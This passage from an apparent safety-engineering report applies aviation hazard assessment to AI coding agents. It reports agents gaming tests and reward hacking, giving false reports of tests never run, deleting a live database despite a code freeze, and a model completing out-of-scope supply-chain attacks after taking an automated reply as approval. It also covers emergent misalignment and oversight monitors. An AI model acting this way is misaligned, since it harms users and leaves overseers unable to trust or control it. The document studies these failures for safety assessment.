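- Safety-critical code: the agent changes the software of an infusion pump, a hospital device that delivers drugs at a set rate. It works on the manufacturer's copy of the program and has no connection to pumps in use.
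- Unattended work with internet access: the agent works on the shop's software overnight and can connect to other computers, and nobody is watching.

The FAA treats the length of a flight and the longest diversion to another airport as factors that can make a failure worse. For an agent, the comparable factor is the time before a person looks at its work. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's figures for its coding agent, Claude Code. The median stretch of work without human intervention lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Long stretches were rare in these data but getting longer, and a developer who tested only typical use would see very few of them.

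The settings can also combine. The FAA has applicants consider aggravating factors together only if they expect the factors to coincide. The trial assumes that nobody lets an agent work on pump software unsupervised. If a manufacturer did so, each failure would need at least the higher of its grades in the two settings.

The FAA wrote its severity classes for aircraft, so this assessment treats the people who run the software or deal with its failures as the crew, and the people whose safety depends on it as the occupants. Extra work for staff rates no higher than major unless someone's safety depends on the software. The classes don't cover lost money or leaked private data, which is a serious gap for a company. A company could add a second scale for these, much as Khlaaf and colleagues wrote their own categories for Codex.

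Testing and review before release do not lower a severity grade, because they make the harm rarer but not milder. The grade can be lower if people can reduce the harm once they notice the failure.

### The trial table

The table covers ten of the twenty combinations of five sub-functions and four failure words. The other ten mostly repeat the same effects. For example, an agent that installs a flawed package nobody asked for does the same damage as one that chooses a flawed package for a requested change. An aircraft maker would have to assess all twenty. In the table, "None" means no safety effect.

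| | Sub-function and failure | Effect | Hobby | Production | Safety-critical | Unattended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading not done | The agent cannot open a file it needs, stops and says so | None | Minor | Minor | Minor |
| 2 | Reading wrong, no sign | The agent follows an outdated instruction and the result looks right | Minor | Major | Catastrophic | Major |
| 3 | Editing not done | An urgent repair does not arrive | None | Major | Major | Major |
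| 4 | Editing done wrongly | The program visibly crashes in use | Minor | Major | Hazardous | Major |
| 5 | Editing wrong, no sign | The program runs but miscalculates | Minor | Major | Catastrophic | Major |
| 6 | Commands done wrongly | The agent deletes more than the user asked | Minor | Major | Major | Major |
| 7 | Commands run when not asked | The agent changes a system that the request did not cover | Minor | Major | Major | Catastrophic |
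| 8 | Installing wrong, no sign | The agent adds a package with a hidden flaw | Minor | Major | Catastrophic | Major |
| 9 | Report not made | Nobody knows what changed | None | Major | Major | Major |
| 10 | Report wrong, no sign | The agent reports that tests passed when it never ran them | Minor | Major | Hazardous | Major |

Severity in row 5 ranges from minor to catastrophic, even when the request, the model and the mistake are the same. Suppose each user asks for a function that converts between units of weight, and the agent gets the conversion factor wrong. In the game, a sack of gold weighs too much, and the hobbyist spends part of an evening finding the bug. In the shop, parcels carry the wrong postage for weeks, and staff have to refund thousands of customers. In the pump, confusing milligrams with micrograms could give a patient a thousand times the intended dose. Every pump of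 that type runs the same software, so several patients could die before anyone connected the deaths.

The severity of a coding agent's mistake can change long after the agent has finished its work. The hobbyist might publish the unit converter as a package, and a pump manufacturer might install it a year later. In that case, nobody could have graded the mistake correctly when the agent made it. Aircraft makers do not have this problem with flight phases, because brakes that fail during taxiing can only cause harm on the ground at that time.

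Warnings matter as much for pumps as for brakes. A pump that visibly stops is graded hazardous rather than catastrophic because nurses can switch to another one, although they may be too busy to do so every time. A pump that keeps running on the wrong figure is catastrophic. Similarly, people are likely to notice a missing report, but a false one may lead them to cancel their own checks, so the trial grades false reports as more severe for pump software.

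Row 7 has its highest grade in the unattended setting because the agent there can reach computers that nobody has listed. An assessor would have to show that none of them controls anything that lives depend on, but cannot do so without a list. If the shop limited the agent to a few named computers, the grade would fall to major.

The grades also depend on assumptions in the setting descriptions, which the assessor would pass on for checking. If the agent could reach the shop's backups, the worst case in row 6 would be a permanent loss. If it could send software to pumps in use, row 7 would be catastrophic for the manufacturer as well.

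### Requirements that follow from the grades

Some of these grades lead to design requirements, as they would in aviation. A silent mistake by the agent in pump software (rows 2, 5 and 8) breaks the FAA's rule on single failures unless an independent safeguard protects the patient from it. So the manufacturer would need someone other than the agent to write tests directly from the medical requirements, and the agent must not be able to change those tests.

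Row 10 leads to a different requirement, that ordinary software log which commands ran and their results, and attach that record to the agent's report. The user then does not have to rely on the model's own account of its tests. A manufacturer can write both requirements before choosing a model.

The FAA's limit of one in a thousand on latent failures applies to the failure's rate multiplied by the time it can go unnoticed, so it would also set a deadline for finding mistakes. Suppose the agent leaves a silent, dangerous mistake in the pump software once in 10,000 hours of work. Someone would then have to find each mistake within ten hours, because 10 ÷ 10,000 is one in a thousand. Automatic tests on every change could meet this limit for the mistakes they cover, but they would miss one that appears only for patients of an unusual weight if nobody thought to test that case.

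### What the probability targets would allow

Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, reported for Reuters in September 2026 that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. If they ran all year, they would complete

30,000 × 8,760 hours ≈ 263 million agent-hours.

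Most of this work does not involve pumps or other safety-critical equipment, so the calculation only gives a sense of scale. One failure condition could occur about 26 times a year at the hazardous limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, and about once every four years at the catastrophic limit of 10⁻⁹.

These limits allow more failures than they appear to. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, say that a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. That implies roughly 100 million flight hours, and 30,000 agents would run for that many hours in under five months. Keeping the chance at one in ten over ten years would require a limit of about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour, some 25 times stricter. The limit also applies to each failure condition separately, and the trial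 has three catastrophic rows for pump software alone.

An hour may also be the wrong unit. Littlewood and Strigini argue that the measure should suit the system. A failure rate suits equipment that controls something continuously, but an emergency shutdown system acts only when something else goes wrong, so it needs a probability of failure each time it is called on. For flight controls, they suggest a rate per flight, because the risk is highest at take-off and landing. For a coding agent, a rate per completed task would be closer to how people use it. For software that screens the agent's commands, the probability of allowing a harmful one would be a better measure.

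Anthropic has such a screen. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that an automatic monitor checks every action by these agents before it takes effect. In August the monitor checked more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. That is at least 21,000 blocks in some 22 million agent-hours, or about one per thousand hours. The rate of blocks may differ from the rate of failures, because the monitor may stop harmless actions and miss harmful ones.

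The figure still allows a rough calculation. If one block in a hundred stopped an action that would have been hazardous, such attempts came at about 10⁻⁵ per hour. To stay within 10⁻⁷, the monitor could miss no more than about one in a hundred. If the actions would have been catastrophic, it could miss no more than one in 10,000. The share of blocks that stopped something serious is a guess, and nobody outside the company can check whether the monitor does that well.

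### Why tests cannot show such rates

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate λ. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than λ, testers need enough failure-free hours to bring that probability down to 5%, so

T = −ln(0.05) ÷ λ ≈ 3 ÷ λ.

For 10⁻⁹ per hour this is about 3 × 10⁹ hours, or some 340,000 years for one copy of the system. A fleet as large as Anthropic's would need much less calendar time:

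| Limit per hour | Failures allowed per year among 30,000 agents | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 30,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ (major) | 2,600 | 300,000 | 10 hours |
| 10⁻⁷ (hazardous) | 26 | 30 million | 6 weeks |
| 10⁻⁹ (catastrophic) | 0.26 | 3 billion | 11 years |

The argument that such testing is impractical predates AI agents. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered software for jobs such as flight control. They calculated that if a system fails once in a billion ten-hour missions, testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a single failure, and testers running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years. They thought cost would rarely allow more than ten copies. One company already routinely runs 30,000 copies of an agent, so the cost objection is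 now somewhat weaker, and six weeks of testing for the hazardous limit looks feasible.

The six-week figure is too optimistic, though, because it assumes testers recognise every failure. Butler and Finelli point out that checking whether an answer is right often takes longer than producing it. In the trial table, the most serious failures in pump software are those that give no sign. Mint reports that a second monitoring system at Anthropic flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of them reach a person. At that rate, people would look at about 300 in six weeks. If neither monitor flagged a wrong calculation, that time would count as failure-free.

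The tests must also resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini explain that a program's reliability depends on the environment it runs in, and that nobody knew how to use tests in one environment to predict reliability in another. The same problem would arise across the four settings. Millions of hours of work on Anthropic's own research code would provide little evidence about pump software, and a pump manufacturer does not have 30,000 agents working on pumps to collect that many hours itself.

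Repairing faults as they appear does not avoid the problem. Statistical models predict a program's reliability from how the intervals between failures lengthen as engineers remove faults. Butler and Finelli applied one to data from a real test program and found that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach their target, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers find the frequent faults early, but the rare ones, which they need to rule out, take longer and longer to find.

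A repair can also add new faults. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that confidence in a repair seems to come only from running the software for a long time without a failure. Repairing a model often means training it further, which changes the weights behind all its behaviour. Strictly, each new version restarts the count of failure-free hours. No version is likely to be in service for the 11 years that the catastrophic limit requires, even if it never fails.

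Engineers can argue that a system is safe without directly proving its software's failure rate. Bishop, of City University in London and the consultancy Adelard, argues that they can claim higher levels of safety by counting outside measures that prevent accidents and the correction of software after failures are detected. Outside measures suit a coding agent well, since a backup it cannot reach limits the harm of any deletion, but correction suits it less well because engineers can fix one line of a program more reliably than one learned behavior of a neural network.

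### Why agent failures are not independent

Engineers usually reach very low failure rates by combining several less reliable parts. In Butler and Finelli's software example, three versions of a program vote on each result, so the system fails only when at least two are wrong at once. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, the system fails in about three runs in a trillion (3 × 10⁻¹²), or about 10⁻⁸ per hour at one run a second. Without independence, the rate could be anywhere up to about 10⁻² per hour, a million times higher.

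Testing cannot show whether versions fail independently at such low failure rates. In another of their examples, a single version fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and two versions fail together at 10⁻⁷. A hundred years of testing would probably not produce a joint failure, and the testers would wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

Experiments at higher failure rates give reason to doubt that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program, written by different people, on a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed together so much more often than independence would predict that Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

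Coding agents are a worse case, because instances of one model have the same weights. If a manufacturer has three instances check each change to the pump software, and the model tends to misread a certain abbreviation for micrograms, all three may approve the same wrong dose. Under the FAA's rule on independence, the three reviewers would earn no more credit than one. Models from different developers might fail together less often, but they learn from much of the same public code, so someone would have to measure how often they fail together.

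In the trial table, a wrong edit and a false report can also have the same cause. An agent that has misunderstood the instructions will write the wrong code and then sincerely describe it as correct, so an assessor could not multiply the probabilities of rows 5 and 10 as if they were independent.

Failures with a shared cause also come in clusters. An update that introduces a faulty behavior can reach all 30,000 agents on the same day. Twenty-six hazardous events in a year give the same average hourly rate whether they are spread out or all happen in one afternoon, but staff would cope much better if they were spread out.

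### What the trial finds and what it misses

The trial works well for finding mistakes in requested work. An assessor who applies the failure words to each sub-function finds silent errors, excessive deletions, hidden flaws in packages and false reports. The assessor can also say what would reduce the harm from most of these.

The table covers unrequested actions only in row 7, "done when not asked". For an agent that can run commands, this failure word covers everything from running the same tests twice to altering another company's server. The assessor can give it a severity class but can't say exactly what the design should prevent.

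Splitting the row would help. An assessor could write separate rows for using a password found in a file, spending money, starting more agents and changing computers outside the project. But the assessor would have to imagine these rows or know about past incidents, and could not tell from the function statement when the list was complete.

Some hazards fall under no row of the table because they arise when the agent performs every function correctly. Suppose a hospital technician asks the agent to silence a pump alarm that keeps waking patients. The agent reads the request correctly, edits the right file, runs the tests and reports accurately. A patient later dies because the alarm did not sound. The same kind of hazard arises when a user asks for software to break into other people's computers and the agent writes it well.

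An assessor could add "done as asked" as a fifth failure word, in line with the UK Ministry of Defence's advice to consider normal performance. This would work for a specific request, such as the one about the alarm. But for the general function, the answer for every sub-function would be that the effect depends on the request. The design would need another function to judge whether a request is safe, and that function would need its own FHA. Deliberate attacks would remain outside the method, as they do in aviation.

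The assessment also misses uses outside coding. A user may ask a coding agent whether two medicines are safe to take together, or have it sort a clinic's patient letters. Neither task changes any software, so the function statement does not cover it and no sub-function can fail. The assessor could widen the statement to "do what the user asks, with the tools granted". This would cover every use, but the statement would no longer define correct work.

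Measured against the four conditions, the trial has mixed results:

- Written before design: mostly met. The functions, settings and severity classes do not depend on any particular model, whereas the Codex team needed a finished model before it could start. Some rows, such as the one on false test reports, were nevertheless easier to think of because earlier agents had done this. Any estimate of probability has to wait for a trained model.
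- Says what correct operation is: partly met. An assessor can check a report against a record of commands. "Editing done wrongly" has no meaning until a user makes a request, and an unclear request leaves it without one.
- Bounded operating conditions: met only inside the examples. "A company's production systems" could mean an online shop or an electricity grid, and row 5 would be catastrophic for many grids. The assessor could grade the rows because each setting stood for one specific product.
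- Everything relevant to safety traces to a listed function, or another analysis catches it: not met. Unrequested actions trace to a single vague row, while harmful requests and uses outside coding trace to none, and the trial includes no other analysis to catch them.

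## Experiments on whether a targeted capability stays within its target and can be forecast

The trial assessment had no row for uses outside coding and only one vague row for actions that nobody requested. These gaps would matter less if training a model to write code changed only its coding, because an assessor could then study coding and treat the rest of the model as unchanged. To write the function list in advance, the assessor would also need to know which abilities the training would produce. Researchers have run experiments since 2025 on whether such training changes only its target, and there is now a short record of forecasts bearing on which abilities training will produce.

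### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security flaws, which means they trained the finished model further on that narrow set of examples. When they then asked it questions unrelated to programming, some of its answers expressed a willingness to kill people, a desire for self-preservation or a goal of taking over the world, although the training examples contained nothing of the kind. They called this effect emergent misalignment. A copy fine-tuned on secure code did not give such answers.

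The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original study reported misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions its team had picked afterwards to show interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, which is the better estimate.

An FHA of "write code" would have caught the flawed code, since the trial table already has a row for wrong edits that give no sign of being wrong. But nothing in that function would lead an assessor to check what the model writes about killing people, so the result counts against the condition that everything relevant to safety traces to a listed function. The severity is harder to judge because the researchers scored written answers, and a violent sentence does little harm unless someone acts on it or the model has tools and acts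 on it itself.

### How far the effect replicates

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and on 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They fine-tuned each open model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and, separately, on secure code, running each fine-tuning twice with different random seeds. They gave every version 240 unfinished sentences on subjects such as deception, power and violence, and had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, score the completions from 0 to 10.

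One of the sentences to complete began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1, a large open model, wrote about ending the friendship after it was trained on secure code, and about confronting the person with a gun after it was trained on insecure code.

GPT-4o got worse again on all six benchmarks, by 23.1 percentage points on deception. Of the 12 open models, three showed the effect in one of two runs, and only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, showed it in both. A developer who checked for side effects on a small model before training a large one would probably have found nothing.

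Schreiber and Goldstein count only the difference between the insecure and secure versions of each model. This isolates the effect of the flawed examples, but it leaves out the effect of fine-tuning on secure code, which an assessor would also want to know. Secure code made some models slightly worse too, and the paper cites work by Rim and colleagues in which harmless fine-tuning alone raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51%. A developer who trains for agentic coding uses mostly good code, so the omitted effect is closer to the ordinary case.

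The researchers think developers can avoid the effect by stopping fine-tuning sooner. Fine-tuning took about 40 steps, and other answers got worse well after the models had learned most of the task. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had 93% of the coding skill at step 8, and its alignment fell sharply after that. In five of the seven runs where misalignment appeared, an earlier version had at least 90% of the skill and no significant misalignment. In the other two, stopping early enough to avoid significant misalignment would have left the model with 75% or 87% of the skill.

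Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, give some reason for caution about this remedy. They tried different training schedules on one narrow task, and no strong run both behaved better elsewhere and matched the original run's training error. The two results can both be true if stopping early slightly reduces accuracy in a way that a skill benchmark does not detect. Either way, a developer can stop at the right step only by choosing tests of unrelated behaviour and running them during training.

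*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts doubt on how stable the effect is. It reports inducing misalignment again, but the results depended on seemingly minor properties of the training data. At first, a few well-behaved examples appeared to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but much of this apparent recovery came from the length of the responses. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly.

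The misalignment rate is also hard to measure. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), it shifts substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold, and a single rate can fail to separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. Schreiber and Goldstein's two judges agreed only moderately. Researchers still don't know why such narrow training has such broad effects.

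An assessor can rely on the finding that the effect exists in some large models, but not on any particular rate. The evidence also does not establish that training for coding always makes a model behave worse outside coding, because most of the open models in the largest test did not show the effect consistently.

### Reward hacking in coding tasks

The experiments above use an artificial fault, since nobody sets out to sell a model that writes insecure code. Reward hacking, such as deleting a failing test, is a more realistic fault because a model can learn it in agentic coding training that rewards passing tests.

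Late in 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to reward hack in the company's own training environments also misbehaved on unrelated evaluations. Outsiders could not check the result directly because they lack Claude's weights and the details of Anthropic's training. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, rebuilt the experiment with public models and tools in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

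They used four models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, from two families, Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS. The models trained on programming problems that they could also "solve" with any of three cheats. The team told them about the cheats in one of two ways:

- In the prompted setting, the instructions described the cheats and asked the model not to use them.
- In the document setting, the model first trained on about 70,000 invented news articles, research papers and blog posts that described the cheats, and its later instructions did not mention them.

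All four models learned to cheat under most variants of the prompted setting, but only the two Olmo models did in the document setting. The team then ran six evaluations of wider misbehaviour and averaged the rates. The highest average they list for a prompted model is 6.4%, and the averages for the document runs that learned to cheat ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%.

A single evaluation produced most of these figures. In the 12.8% run, the model framed a colleague 65% of the time, while none of the other rates the team lists for that run exceeded 5.5%. An average would hide this tendency, which is serious in an agent that reports on its work to a team. The change is also narrower than "the model became misaligned" suggests.

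Golechha and colleagues consistently found cheating, but they found wider misbehaviour only in some cases. For two of the four models, reading the invented documents raised the misbehaviour score before any coding training began. Anthropic had not seen this in its own experiment. Part of the effect in those two models may therefore come from what they read about cheating. The team also ran a third setting by mistake, which combined the other two. In that setting, the largest model misbehaved significantly less than its comparison models.

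In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 artificial coding answers that cheated by changing tests, skipping them or writing in the expected results. The cheating models scored 0% on the main misalignment evaluation. The researchers then tried three measures of deception, and rates rose substantially on all three for GPT-4o and on two for a second model, o3-mini. An assessor with only the first evaluation would have concluded that the side effects stayed within coding.

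It is also unclear how far cheating on code carries over to cheating elsewhere, and *Countdown-Code* (2026) leaves the question open. It presents a small testbed in which models can write to both the program and the files that check it. Models that could do the mathematics honestly took the shortcut instead, but the work covers only this one kind of access.

The cheating is easy to assess against the four conditions, because deleting a test already counts as a failure if the function is "repair the program". Framing a colleague falls under no coding function, so, like the violent answers, it counts against the condition on tracing. The case is stronger here because the training resembles what developers actually do, but the replication is too uneven to show how often this would happen in a commercial model.

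### Cyber skill that came with coding

Training can also add abilities the developer did not target. AISI tests models on a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The evaluators explicitly direct the model to attack and give it access to the network.

| Model | Complete attacks | Average steps completed |
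|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| GPT-5.5, first test | 2 of 10 | Not given |
| GPT-5.5, later result | 3 of 10 | Not given |

The figures for Opus 4.6 and the first Mythos Preview come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the first GPT-5.5 result, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the later ones. The network had no defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. With ten attempts per model, a difference between two and three successes is too small to distinguish the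 models.

According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks, and the model's security skill came from training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI also sees attack skills increasingly emerging as a by-product of general improvements rather than of explicit training. For GPT-5.5, this is AISI's interpretation, not OpenAI's account of its training.

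Two companies' models reached about the same level within weeks of each other. This fits the by-product explanation, but it would also fit both companies privately training for the same skill, and outsiders cannot inspect the training data to check. Even if Anthropic set no security tasks, training on large amounts of public code and technical writing will have exposed its model to plenty of material on security.

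By the developer's account, the targeted capability was coding, and the model also acquired the ability to break into networks. This is the clearest evidence against using the targeted capability as a complete function list, because the unlisted ability can do more harm than most coding mistakes. It bears on the condition that everything relevant to safety traces to a listed function. This failure is easier to explain than the one with the violent answers. Repairing faults requires finding them, so an assessor could have thought of intrusion before any test showed it.

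### Unrequested attacks in simulation

The tests on The Last Ones measure what a model can do when evaluators tell it to attack. To assess uncommanded operation, an assessor needs to know what a model does when its instructions leave a target out. AISI published a result on this on its blog on 28 September 2026. Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, it had put the model through a simulated security test and counted how often the model completed an attack on software outside the test's scope.

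Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports such attacks in 29.2% of runs for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. After the evaluators changed the instructions to limit the test explicitly to certain named local systems, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed such attacks. It often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement and sometimes took this as approval.

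The classifiers meant to block such activity were off during these runs. The model may also have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. AISI thinks the model might attempt the same outside a simulation. AISI's own agents had gone beyond their permitted scope in 10 of 122 earlier test runs, in some cases against real people and organisations.

By contrast, OpenAI's documentation describes GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. One of OpenAI's own tests simulated internal tasks from its current coding product. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour in 54,218 tasks for GPT-6 Astra, against 73 flags for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is about one flag per 1,600 tasks for GPT-6 Astra and, if both models did the same number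 of tasks, one per 740 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The newer model did worse than the older one in AISI's simulation and better in OpenAI's. Both results could be right, because AISI built a situation in which an attack outside the scope would help with the job, while OpenAI sampled everyday work, where such an attack would rarely help. Even within OpenAI's count, the newer model had fewer flags overall but more for searching for credentials, such as passwords.

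These experiments bear on two of the conditions. Once AISI had written down which parts of the environment were in scope, it could tell correct runs from incorrect ones and count departures, so a statement of authorised scope supplies a standard of correct operation for this kind of failure. The experiments give less support to the condition on bounded operation. Uncommanded attacks occurred at a rate of 29.2% in one setting, and serious flags of any kind occurred at well under 0.1% in another, so an assessor cannot use either figure without showing that the product's conditions resemble the test's. The first figure is more relevant to a security company's agent, and the second is probably more relevant to an agent that updates a shop's website.

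### Forecasting the level of a known skill

An FHA needs forecasts only when an assessor cites a model's limits as a reason to call a hazard unlikely, as the Codex team did, or when a new ability should have had its own entry in the list.

AISI has measured cyber skill for long enough to have a trend. It estimates how long a human expert would take over each task in a test set, and finds the longest tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. If the doubling time is d months, the length grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) after t months, so the two estimates already differ by a factor of two after one year:

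2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 and 2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview completed all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. AISI says its curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law, so it would be unfair to call this a failed forecast. But an assessor who had used either the November or the February estimate to decide what next year's model could not do would have underestimated the model, which is the more dangerous error.

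The measurement is also fragile. AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text that the model reads or writes) per task, partly because success rates without the limit are too high to calculate a task length. The trend thus describes models working under a limit that a real attacker would not have to follow. AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and few timings from human experts for those. Performance can also jump without a new release. The later version of Mythos Preview kept the same name but had twice as many successes on The Last Ones as the first version.

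AISI also spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December it announced that two models had solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

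The comparison is slightly unfair to the forecasters, because a configuration error started the models further inside the network than AISI had intended and so made the problem easier than the one in the prediction. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) also notes that the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main protections were off, and that nobody was responding to the attack. But AISI presumably knew most of these conditions when it made the prediction, and the configuration error does not explain why every run of one model failed while every completed run of its successor succeeded.

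The jump shows the risk of interpolating between models' results. If an assessor had tested GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy and recorded zero successes, the next model in the series would have achieved a perfect score with no intermediate result to indicate that the skill was developing. The median cost of a successful run also fell quickly, from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

Forecasts over shorter periods have not been much more accurate. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) describes an attempt to predict how training runs would continue using language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Across the different sources of runs, no model consistently beat the rule of repeating the last score. GPT-5.6 Sol's error rose by 27% when it got the full context of a run instead of the curve alone. The models also predicted gains on stretches where scores stayed flat.

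Prediction works better for very simple skills with a known mechanism. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) studies induction, the ability to notice that a passage repeats an earlier one and continue it the same way. In small public models, this ability appears suddenly during training. Shortly before it appears, the network develops a component that looks back at the preceding piece of text, and the study uses this component as an early warning. The warning came before the skill in all seven public series of models examined.

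They had also registered a prediction comparing this warning with a simpler one, a threshold on the model's training error. It was wrong about both, because their signal led by more than they had predicted and the threshold also did better than they expected. In all five series where they made the comparison, the skill appeared after about 2.1 billion tokens, which suggests that the set-up of the training run fixes the timing. If so, anyone repeating a run can predict when the skill will appear, but developers of frontier models rarely repeat runs. One small model later lost much of the skill as training continued, so developers may need to recheck even a confirmed ability in the finished model.

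These results bear on the condition that someone can write the function statement before design. A developer can list "agentic coding" or "finding security faults" in advance but can't reliably predict how good the model will be at them, and the errors with the most serious consequences for safety have been underestimates. For a skill already on the list, an assessor can avoid the need for a forecast by assuming the worst, much as an engineer assumes a component will fail. For example, an assessor who assumes that the agent can break into any computer it can reach would require limits on which computers it can reach. These limits may be stricter than a weak model needs.

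### Naming an ability or failure that nobody has seen

Assuming the worst works only for skills that someone has thought of. In every forecast above, the researchers already had a test for the skill and wanted to know when a model would pass it or how well it would do. Researchers in the induction study could look for an early warning because others had worked out what induction is and which parts of a network produce it. For an ability nobody has identified yet, researchers don't know which parts to watch.

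Zhang and colleagues come closest to predicting a side effect. They recorded a model's internal activity as it read the evaluation questions, before any narrow fine-tuning, and used it to predict the detailed alignment scores after the fine-tuning. A developer might use this method to learn in advance which answers a planned round of coding training will make worse. However, the method needs a list of questions, and it covers only the final stage of training, after pretraining has supplied most of the model's abilities.

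The replication of emergent misalignment shows that small models are also a poor guide to new behaviour in large ones. Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between a model's size and the strength of the effect, but they could identify this trend only after someone had discovered the effect in a large model. An earlier study they cite, which covered only models of up to 32 billion parameters, found a weak trend in the opposite direction.

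AISI knew which skill it was testing on Zero Energy, but the models still behaved in ways it had not seen on its earlier test networks. Given only the objective, they formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools. A function list that included "attack a network" would have covered the outcome but not the method, and an assessor who based the safeguards on known methods could have missed the new one.

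AISI could count the unrequested attacks behind the 29.2% result because agents had already made such attacks in earlier incidents. It says that information from those incidents was valuable in assessing the model, and it thinks the method could scale up considerably to find related failures. But it calls spotting failures that no earlier model has shown "an urgent and open technical question".

This limits the condition on tracing more than the condition on timing. A developer who writes a list after training but before release still has time to choose tools and permissions, as in the trial assessment. But if the tests come from past incidents and what the testers can imagine, testing the finished model does not complete the list, which is still limited by the record of what agents have already done.

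## Incidents and usage records compared with the trial assessment

Testers who can look only for failures that someone has already seen or imagined depend heavily on records of real incidents. This section compares the trial table with what agents did in six cases between July 2025 and July 2026. The comparison is based on the agent's actions, whether or not its task was coding, because an agent that can run commands can do similar damage on any task. All six cases happened before the trial table existed, so a match shows only that a row covers the case, not that an assessor would have thought of the row beforehand.

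### Deletions by coding agents

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out the coding agent of the programming platform Replit. The project was under a freeze that ruled out changes to live systems. According to Lemkin's posts, reported by Fortune (2025), the agent still deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page also lists invented test results and a false claim that nobody could undo the deletion. Vanlightly recounts in a blog post that Lemkin ignored this claim and recovered the data by returning the database to an earlier state. Most of this account comes from Lemkin, but Tom's Hardware reports that Replit's chief executive apologised, which supports the main facts.

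Rows 6 and 10 of the trial table describe the case closely. In row 6 the agent deletes more than the user asked, and in row 10 it reports tests that it never ran. The grade of major for company systems also fits, because the data survived. But the table covers each failure separately, and here the false report could have made the deletion worse. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he would have lost the data for good. An assessor who followed the FAA's practice of examining malfunctions together would have had a reason to look at this pair.

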